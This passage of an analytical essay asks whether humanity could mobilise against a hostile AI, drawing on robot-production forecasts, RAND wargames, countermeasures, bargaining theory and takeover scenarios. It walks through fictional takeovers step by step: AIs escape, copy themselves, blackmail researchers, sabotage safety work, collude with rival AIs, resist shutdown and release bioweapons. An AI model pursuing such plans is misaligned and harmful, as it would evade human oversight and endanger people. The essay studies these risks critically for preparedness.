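His first figure looks too high in 2026. The largest training runs up to 2025 used thousands of times fewer than 10³⁰ operations, and AI has improved faster than he expected. If 10²⁷ operations were enough for a human-level system, the same division would give about 300,000 copies, not 300 million. That is close to what others now expect in the short run. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two.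 Cotra, in a later post for Planned Obsolescence, expects "millions of researchers" once AI contributes more to AI research than people do.

But even if training takes little computing power, the copies needn't be scarce, because AI companies own far more computers than they use for a single training run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for ten copies on Karnofsky's assumption, so ten million such chips could run a hundred million copies. The least certain number is the computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky used a tenth of the central estimate in the report he drew on, so the total could easily be ten times smaller, and nobody will know until a human-level system exists.

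### Turning money into an army

In the comments under his own article, Lee addressed the part of Karnofsky's post he found hardest to believe. He argued that an AI that wanted an army couldn't simply hire people and start building killer robots, even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the rich world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and an airport. Small workshops could make small arms, but Lee doesn't think those would win a global war.

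This argument is convincing about a private army but much less so about an army that a government wants, because the government would issue the permits itself and might welcome the AI's help. Karnofsky's default story is closer to the second case. He expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, until AI systems help to run companies, robots and weapons. Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he wants to keep it away from weapons and vital infrastructure.

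An AI could gain resources by trading, by finding human partners or by running systems that people hand over to it. Trade suits a disembodied mind best, but an AI can only buy what somebody is willing to sell. Human partners can do physical work and have legal rights, but they make their own decisions. To gain control of systems that people hand over, an AI doesn't have to buy anything or persuade anyone except by providing good service. Those systems include weapons, as they do in most of the famous stories.

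### Robots that build robots

Today, a country that doubles its car factories needs twice as many car workers. If robots could do the work, the factories could produce their own workers, and those workers could build more factories. Writers on AI use the term *industrial explosion* for the very fast growth that might follow.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how AI could speed up industrial growth in three stages. At first AI would direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Once robots replaced the workers, factories using existing technology could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might do so in days or weeks. Nobody has built such machines, so this last estimate relies partly on a comparison with living things. The early growth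 depends on a great many people following an AI's instructions.

The most detailed estimate of how fast an economy run by machines could grow comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. It uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. When machines do all the work, workers become one more product in the table, and a method developed by John von Neumann gives the fastest rate at which the whole system can grow. Binder applied this method to American data on 402 industries and found that output could double about once a year. With construction delays it would still double in well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its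 output would take 20 months.

These rates are far above today's because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be useless without people to staff them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had expected slower growth of tens of percent a year in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). At 30% a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. He thought the leading country could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Both he and Binder are writing about rival countries. A hostile AI would get these advantages only if it controlled the robots.

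A doubling calculation needs a starting stock. According to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. If the stock doubles every T years, the number after t years is

5 million × 2^(t/T)

| Years from the start | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Growing 9% a year, as in 2025 |
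|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| 3 | 40 million | 14 million | 6.5 million |
| 5 | 160 million | 28 million | 7.7 million |
| 10 | 5.1 billion | 160 million | 12 million |

If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be one for every person of working age after ten years, compared with about eighty at the present growth rate. With yearly doubling, starting with only 50,000 robots would add less than seven years. A few years can decide a war, though. Binder points out that if economies double yearly, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

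The timeline in the table hasn't started, because today's industrial robots are mostly arms fixed to factory floors and can't build more arms without people. In Binder's model of the transition, the economy takes several years to double. Electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods rise at first because investors compete for machinery and builders. Factories may also hire more people. So a hostile AI would need human workers most while it was trying to replace them.

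### What might slow it down

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI ask how quickly production could grow in the early years if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work while people still ran the factories. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

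Components such as cameras and batteries are plentiful. The tightest limit is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought every reducer. If a surge in demand began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimates leave out robots that build robots, which would matter later.

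Past surges in demand give more support to the idea of an industrial explosion. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, and tank output about 4.5-fold. So doubling the output of one product every year has been done before. But much of that growth came from converting car plants, and nobody has ever doubled a whole economy that way.

Binder answers the most common objections. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would hardly matter. Oil would run short, but an economy that gave up fossil fuels would still double about every two years. If companies and governments adopt the technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the explosion in growth would be delayed by a few years but not prevented. If one country bans the robots, another will welcome them and grow rich.

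Binder's reply about jobs that machines can't do applies less well to a hostile AI than to a country. He says that if one task in twenty still needs people, production can grow twentyfold before labour runs out, because the people who used to do the other nineteen can help. But they have to be willing, and in a war between people and machines they could stop production by refusing to do the remaining task.

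### Robots in late 2026

Industrial robots are spreading steadily. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* (2026), a Romanian report on findings by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is healthy growth for an old industry but far from explosive. IFR (2026) separately counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, up 24%.

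The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, though from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 in 2025. *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on research by the firm Counterpoint, puts shipments at more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 figure. But shops, amusement parks and public transport drove most of the growth, and the robots in factories and warehouses are still mostly being tested.

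The machines have also become cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour employee would pay for itself in six weeks, or 1,000 hours of work. If Lee is right about repairs, many robots would not manage that many hours.

Robots may have to take over fewer jobs than it seems. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, Binder leaves out teachers, waiters and everyone else who would not be needed in an economy that only built machines, then breaks the remaining jobs into tasks. More than half of these tasks are unnecessary or could be done by a remote worker, 6% consist of driving or operating machines, and 8% of reading instruments or inspecting things. Only a third need movement and skilled hands. Half of that third is in factories, where engineers can rearrange the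 work to suit robots, and the rest is outdoors or in maintenance and repair.

Some physical work is already automated. Driverless taxis run in more than ten American cities, driverless trucks haul ore, and Amazon has over a million mobile robots in its warehouses. But wiring is still assembled almost entirely by hand, because cables are floppy and nearly every design is different. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks today's humanoids will not learn real dexterity, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and current methods do not reproduce them. Binder replies that people with two-pronged hooks in place of hands can farm and weld. This is a good answer for most tasks, but those people also have human brains and someone to mend a broken hook.

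Most of the new machines are in or from China. Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, and China expects to build more than 100,000 this year. That total is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's unless it includes robots that Counterpoint leaves out. Either way, an AI that wanted a robot workforce soon would have to get it largely from factories in China, where the government could use its army against it.

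## Could humanity mobilise against a hostile AI?

Mobilising against a hostile AI would require at least that people recognise the threat, that enough of those in charge agree on a response, and that they act while people still hold most of the world's resources. Humanity could lose by failing at any one of these, even if its factories were undamaged. China's government, for example, could send soldiers into a robot factory that an AI was misusing, but only if somebody in Beijing knew about the misuse and gave the order in time.

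Three things helped the United States mobilise in December 1941. The attack on Pearl Harbor showed Americans who their enemy was, Congress declared war the next day with a single vote against, and no enemy could bomb the car plants that switched to making tanks. A clever machine would try to avoid an open attack that united people against it.

### What people still own

At present people own nearly everything. Nine governments together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and governments worldwide spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity that year. Grid operators could in principle cut off their power and keep supplying almost everyone else, although many data centres have diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or two.

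AI computing is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% in China. So if the two governments agreed, they could switch off most of the machines that an advanced AI would need.

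That is less reassuring if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere. On Holden Karnofsky's assumptions about how much computing a human-level mind needs, ten thousand untracked chips could run about a hundred thousand copies. Governments track chips much less carefully than uranium, and analysts estimate that smugglers took at least ten thousand chips into China in 2024 alone.

### Who is attacking?

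*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, describes four exercises that tested how officials might recognise an AI attack. RAND is an American research organisation that became known for its work on nuclear strategy. Fifty people took part in all, about a third of them current or former government officials. Each group spent two hours playing the president's senior security advisers.

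The crisis begins with a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. If China was responsible, the players considered it an act of war and wanted America to move quickly to prevent a Chinese attempt on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down the world's networks. It would be hard for America to prepare to fight China while joining forces with it, so the players could do little until they knew who the attacker was.

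A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking control of factories. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines but didn't know which ones those were, or whether the government could do it. Some of this pessimism comes from the script, which gave the AI a week's head start. But a week is quick for identifying who is behind a cyberattack. The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry attack of 2017.

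The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was attacking, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable robots and drones.

Real warnings would probably be smaller and more ambiguous than 26 deaths in one city. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The article also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Officials who treat each such case as an isolated fault may well be right until one is part of an attack. An AI testing its opponents, as Archos does in *Robopocalypse*, would want officials to mistake its actions for isolated faults.

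Governments can act quickly when they can see the harm. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about two weeks after its users began flooding the social network X with fake sexual images of real women and some children. Malaysia followed a day later. But everyone knew which company was responsible, and blocking one chatbot caused those countries very little disruption. Covid-19 is a better guide to disruptive decisions. The World Health Organization declared a global emergency on 30 January 2020, and most European governments closed their schools only in the middle of March. Once governments had committed themselves, they had vaccines within a year.

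### How much time would people have?

Mobilising would not help if the AI could kill everyone in an afternoon. A separate RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering scenarios involving nuclear weapons, diseases and changes to the climate.

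The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely of the three methods to wipe out humanity. Even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, the team expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. Diseases were more dangerous. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. A combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find the communities that had cut themselves off. The third method was to make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, would make the earth too hot for people to live anywhere.

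According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team counted the gases as a true extinction threat but found it unclear what AI would contribute. It could not rule out disease as a cause of extinction. It also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough.

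This is mostly good news for anyone hoping to mobilise, because making and hiding that much gas would take a long time, and people can watch for each of the four requirements. But an AI could defeat humanity without causing extinction. Eight hundred thousand scattered survivors could not mobilise against it, and an AI that wanted to rule people would not need to kill them all. The team also examined only methods that people already understand. It acknowledged that an attacker could combine them, for example by firing missiles at the places a disease had missed.

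### Three last resorts

An AI might already have spread across the globe by the time officials were sure it was hostile. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could then do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes that officials have already decided the AI is about to cause a catastrophe.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, data centres might survive, because they are often built rather like windowless metal buildings, which cut the pulse's strength tenfold. The explosions would also badly damage the power grid, which people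 need too, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

Another option is to shut down the internet. America has some advantage because nine of the twelve organisations that run the internet's central address book are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all twelve stopped running it, most attempts to look up a website would fail after about a day. But the address book exists mainly to spare people from remembering long numbers, which an AI can do. Cutting the physical connections would be harder still, since there are more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and the private networks of large companies. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt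 most traffic. This would slow the AI's spread but wouldn't remove existing copies, and people would have to organise the rest of the fight without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. His colleague Edward Geist had imagined "digital vermin", digital organisms that escape from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer adapts the idea into programs that would break into one computer after another, modify themselves to survive there, and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A more ambitious version would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks this option is more promising than his other two, but still highly speculative.

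Those hunting a rogue AI might not need to be as intelligent as it is. The AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines whose owners were trying to keep it out, while the hunters could use whole data centres. If power is intelligence multiplied by resources, the hunters' extra computing power could make up for a considerable gap in intelligence. titotal suggested much the same after his chess games against Stockfish.

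Vermeer points out that restrictions strict enough to keep a hunter program under human control might also make it too slow to win. Without them, people would have a second powerful program loose on the world's computers, and might learn only afterwards whether they could trust it. Testing such programs now, while the most capable systems are still fairly weak, seems much safer than writing them during a crisis.

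Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a few data centres, because they would not reach an AI that had spread everywhere. His results are discouraging about the late stages of a war, but they give little reason not to act early.

### Why two rational sides might fight

People and a hostile AI could also try to avoid a war by making a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard theory from the study of war to ask whether they would. He treats the two sides as bargaining over a pot of resources. If one side's chance of winning a war is p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the pot, then the two sides can expect

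p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d)

If war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, the shares the two sides can expect from fighting add up to 1 − d, which is less than the total. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of everything, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

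One reason wars happen is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If each believes its own chance is 70%, each expects to get 56% of the pot by fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI. Its abilities are hard to measure, people and machines have never fought a war, and many people may think an AI could never beat them. Either side might also bluff.

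Shifts in power are a deeper problem because they can cause a war even when both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose there is one pot now and another of the same size later, and a war today would settle who gets both. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war now but will have a 95% chance later, and war would again destroy a fifth.

1. By fighting now, people can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of each pot, or 1.44 in all.
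2. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the second pot, which leaves them 0.24.
3. Even if the AI gave them the whole of the first pot, they would have only 1.24, so they fight.

Under a better deal, the AI would take a quarter of the second pot and leave people everything else, and both sides would get more than they could expect from war. But nothing would make the AI keep this promise once it became strong. Goldstein compares this to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a weapon there. An off switch raises the same problem, because an AI that accepted one would give up the power it needed to enforce the rest of the bargain.

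The same reasoning gives a hostile AI one more motive for Bostrom's treacherous turn, or for attacking early because it expects people to.

Once a war started, it could be hard to limit. Human enemies often hold back from certain acts, such as bombing cities or using gas, because each side has something similar to lose. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in our cities. He suggests slowing the growth of AI abilities, letting AI systems trade and own property so that peace is worth more to them, and even giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica. It is hard to say whether an AI would care about Antarctica.

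His analysis covers only AI with roughly human power. It would not apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. It also treats humanity as a single player, which is a generous assumption.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might each prefer to keep their own AI and stop everybody else's. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, tries to turn this rivalry into a safeguard. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing data centres. Since every country would expect this, none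 would try to build such an AI.

The main objection is that nobody could tell when to attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable line to cross, while progress towards superintelligence has no such line. A new power station is visible from space, but a better way of training AI might exist only in a few people's heads. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to watch than the plan assumes. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, accepts the plan's picture of the rivalry but doubts that the threats would be believable.

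Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any great power would act to stop a rival from taking an unbeatable lead. If they are right, countries will be tempted to sabotage one another's projects anyway, and agreed rules could make that less dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for rules, but it doesn't solve the problem of seeing what a rival is doing.

The plan is also about governments, and a hostile AI might be under nobody's control by the time it acted. Still, countries that had practised watching and disabling data centres would be better prepared to fight one. They would also be easier to fool, because in a world where everyone expected sabotage, Washington might well blame Beijing if an AI damaged an American data centre.

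### The price of acting early

The easiest time to act is before anyone is sure that action is necessary. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this as a general problem with technology. While a technology is easy to change, we can't foresee why we should, and by the time we see the need, changing it has become slow and expensive. Switching off an AI system that a few programmers use is an inconvenience, but switching off one that runs hospitals, banks and power grids might kill people. Any government that did so would have to explain those deaths without being able to prove that it had prevented a catastrophe.

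Governments weren't close to making such sacrifices at the start of 2025. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in three rounds on 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts doubted most of the measures, and their doubts grew with each round. The findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

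An early mistake by the AI might change people's minds. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which an AI doesn't dare to design a cleverer successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. Instead, it escapes from its makers while it is only about as capable as a person. Alarmed employees tell the public, and people fight an enemy they might be able to beat. This depends on the employees speaking up, and on neither the AI nor its makers knowing how to build an AI that shares their goals.

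A patient AI, like Asimov's Machines, might never give people a reason to mobilise. If they kept handing work over to it, they might still legally own every power station long after they had lost the ability to run one without its advice, and there would have been no obvious moment to resist.

That is a good reason to prefer defences that don't depend on identifying the enemy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise puts resilience at the centre of national AI strategy. This could mean power stations that engineers can run by hand, and communications that don't use the internet. These would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack or a bad storm, so a government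 could pay for them without first persuading anyone that machines might rebel.

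## Do forecasts written as stories make the same assumption?

The players in RAND's exercises responded to an invented cyberattack. People who worry about AI have written much longer stories of this kind. A *forecast scenario* is a story that its author offers as a prediction, or at least as something that could really happen. It usually includes dates, sums of money and thinly disguised companies, so readers can check it as the dates pass. Some authors use the form mainly for planning. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, contains five scenarios, ranging from a slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test one policy against all of them. Other authors are trying to predict what will happen.

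Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on Cortés and Pizarro, has the best-known record of forecasting through stories. He published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In the story, AI systems reason step by step, the United States imposes sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs cost $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that anyone who missed the publication date might take it for a somewhat garbled history of the previous four years. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because he was helping Kokotajlo with his next forecast. The successful predictions were about technology and trade, and nobody has a record of forecasting machine takeovers.

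### A takeover in a week

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022 to show that a very fast takeover might need only techniques that researchers already had.

1. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook leaves a fairly small AI training overnight. Some of its tasks need live internet access. By luck, it becomes far more capable than anyone expected.
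2. It reads about Clippy, an imaginary AI that seizes the world to make paperclips, and notices the resemblance to itself. It works out that controlling its own reward would pay better than any task. It breaks into a badly written website and copies itself there.
3. On Friday it finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency, creates coins for itself and sells them. On Saturday it rents computers with the money, using faked faces for video calls with the sales staff.
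4. On Sunday it finds a flaw in the Linux operating system and takes over about a billion devices.
5. On Monday it smears and blackmails the security researchers who might stop it. A government AI recognises the attack and tells its managers to push the big red button. They have no authority to push buttons, so they run the analysis again, and hijacked drones help to destroy it.
6. On Thursday people start shutting down large parts of the internet, but a much improved Clippy is ready. Within a month, microscopic machines have disposed of the human race.

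Clippy starts with no money or machines of its own, so the story relies on nearly the strongest form of the assumption that the smarter side wins. Most of the week is fairly believable, because finding software flaws, stealing cryptocurrency and lying on video calls require little except thought. Branwen writes that every tenfold increase in computing power gains Clippy roughly 200 Elo points, so ten thousand times the power would gain 800, enough to beat its former self 99 times in 100. But Elo ratings describe play from equal positions, and Clippy's opponents start with all the laboratories.

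That matters in the last step, when the microscopic machines appear without a chemist, a workshop or a failed batch. Branwen writes only that Clippy "already knows what needs to be done, and does it". It is also odd that one modest training run produces such a mind when thousands of slightly weaker ones had done nothing remarkable.

### Sable and U3

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their argument with a story about an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on mathematics problems. Sable doesn't think in a human language, so nobody notices when it starts planning to escape. It steals a copy of itself, gets money online, and finds people to work for it, many of whom don't know what they are working for. Then it has a laboratory make a virus that seems mild but later gives people cancer, and it designs the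 treatments. With so many workers dead or ill, governments and companies turn over more chips, robots and work to AI. Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent only after this, and then finishes off humanity with technology that people can't understand.

This plan is slower than the sudden strike in "AGI Ruin". Sable needs people to build its robots, and the epidemic gives them a reason to do it. Before the virus, Sable controls some stolen computers, some money and a few helpers. It relies on intelligence alone to make the virus work. The virus has to spread worldwide, stay mild for long enough, and then cause the right diseases, and Sable can't test it on a population first.

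Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" in February 2025. His AI, U3, already does most of the research at the company that made it, and has hidden copies running elsewhere. It helps push the United States and China into a war, then releases engineered microbes during the fighting. U3 has prepared a few protected bases, where human recruits help it build up a robot workforce, and it keeps a small number of people alive at the end. Clymer therefore accounts for who will maintain the machines, but as with Sable, the microbes work on the first real attempt.

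### Running the economy first

Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (2023) contains a much slower kind of story. Alexander takes his title from Tom Davidson's Compute-Centric Framework report, which forecasts fast but continuous progress, with no sudden leap by one machine. In the story, millions of AI assistants at about human level take over office work, then research, then most of the economy. Governments may also put them in charge of the armed forces because rival countries are doing so. The AIs' goals turn out to differ a little from ours, but they own nearly everything by the time the difference matters.

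Alexander asks what would happen to people then, and compares them to Native Americans, who lost their wars but kept some land and rights. He gives three possible reasons: enough settlers came to feel that taking the rest was wrong, the remaining tribes could do more damage than their land was worth, and other minorities feared that they might be next. Machines may not feel that way about taking what we have left, and our power to do damage would shrink every year. We might still be useful allies in quarrels between groups of machines. But all the copies of one company's model might share the same values, leaving three to ten groups that could make treaties with one another and ignore us. Kokotajlo told Alexander that he saw only about a 5% chance of people surviving under a shared legal system with AIs like these.

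People might see all this coming and still fail to stop it. Native people who knew that Europeans threatened their independence often invited them to intervene in local disputes anyway. A leader losing a civil war, for example, might offer the British a foothold in return for military help. The machines in this story need to be good employees, but hardly any step depends on superior intelligence.

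*AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, combines the two kinds of plot. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from over a hundred people. They also wrote two endings, and people keep control in only one. The other goes like this:

1. By September 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, relies on Agent-4 for its research. Training has rewarded success more reliably than honesty, so Agent-4 mostly wants to go on doing research and avoid being shut down.
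2. Tests show that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been using its intelligence to do that work badly. Someone leaks the findings. A committee of company and government members votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese company is two months behind.
3. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of the year Agent-5 is advising cabinet members and generals, who would feel lost without it.
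4. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart secretly reach an agreement. Each tells its own country's generals that the other country is building terrible weapons. Both countries set up industrial zones where workers follow an AI's instructions through phones and special glasses.
5. Once there are enough robots to do without people, the AI in AI 2027 kills them with a biological weapon.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is smarter than any person by late 2027 and might be able to stage a coup, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore don't assume that the smarter side wins from any position. In their scenario, the AI wins after two governments have set up industrial zones for it and Wall Street has invested trillions of dollars in equipping it.

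These forecasts do rely on intelligence to speed up the equipping. By the end of 2028 in *AI 2027*, the zones are making a million robots a month, or twelve million a year. Denain and Rivière's highest figure, for factories run by people, was 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The robots in *AI 2027* needn't all be humanoids, but the gap is still large. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander notes that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI research, and building times and regulations to slow AI's effects on the economy. In *AI 2027* the machine becomes superintelligent through better software before it has to get anything built.

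### Losing without a battle

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote "What failure looks like" in 2019 because he thought a sudden coup was the wrong picture of AI catastrophe. Machine learning is good at pursuing whatever we can measure. We can measure reported crimes more easily than crime, and whether people feel well informed more easily than whether they are. As AI gets better at improving the figures, they become a worse guide to what we wanted, and human judgement gradually loses its influence on events without any attack by machines. In the second half of the essay, some systems have also learned to seek influence for its own sake. They behave well until a war or a disaster puts everything under strain, and then so many fail at once that people can't recover.

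In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues leave out even the influence-seeking machines. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need soldiers and taxpayers. Governments funded by oil are often less responsive to their citizens than governments funded by taxes. If AI did all the work and paid all the taxes, every government might become less responsive in the same way.

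A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to stories of this kind that factories would have nothing to make if people had become too poor to buy anything. Another reader replied that the factories would make what the AIs needed. That is possible, but somebody would have to let machines own things and spend money, and voters could object if they still had a vote. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture together, with each loss making the others harder to reverse.

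Humanity can also lose a war it does not fight in. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ben Zweibelson, who writes for the US Marine Corps' university press, opens with a short piece of fiction. America and China each develop an AI beyond human ability, and three years of great prosperity follow. The American AI keeps asking for full control of the country's defences, arguing that nothing else can stop the Chinese one. On 27 May 2030 it gets that control. Within 12 hours the Chinese AI judges that an attack is almost certain and strikes. Neither AI may harm humans, so they destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology. People are left with the technology of the seventeenth century and are unsure who won.

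The start of the war is more convincing than its result. Goldstein's arithmetic explains why a side that is about to fall behind might attack at once, and the American machine causes the danger it warned about. Zweibelson had already suggested in *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) that a country with a single AI making all its decisions might set off a war with countries still trying to build one. But he doesn't explain how two computers could make so much technology unusable in a few hours without hurting anyone. People would also still have books, bicycles and engineers, which the seventeenth century mostly lacked. The plot still depends on intelligence being able to cause this destruction, but the two machines are evenly matched, so neither wins.

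### "The exact route doesn't matter"

| Story | What the machine controls before it strikes | Where intelligence alone carries the plot |
|---|---|---|
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | One website's server, then a billion hacked devices | Microscopic machines that work within a month |
| Astral Codex Ten's tales | Most of the economy, perhaps the armed forces | Almost nowhere |
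| Clymer's U3 | A company's research, hidden copies, a few bases | Microbes that work the first time |
| *AI 2027* | Factories, robots, weapons and the trust of two governments | A successor loyal to its maker; very fast factories |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Stolen computers, money, hired helpers | A virus with delayed effects |
| Zweibelson's two AIs | The defences of two countries | The ruin of nearly all technology in hours |

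Reviewers have mostly attacked the steps in the right-hand column. In a review of the book, Alexander found Sable's story needlessly dramatic, because so much depends on one new way of using many chips together. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a sharper objection to *AI 2027* in 2025. He argued that the AI's ability to attack grows enormously in the story, while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. Since AI is also transforming medicine in the story, people ought to have much better vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring by the time the AI releases its weapon.

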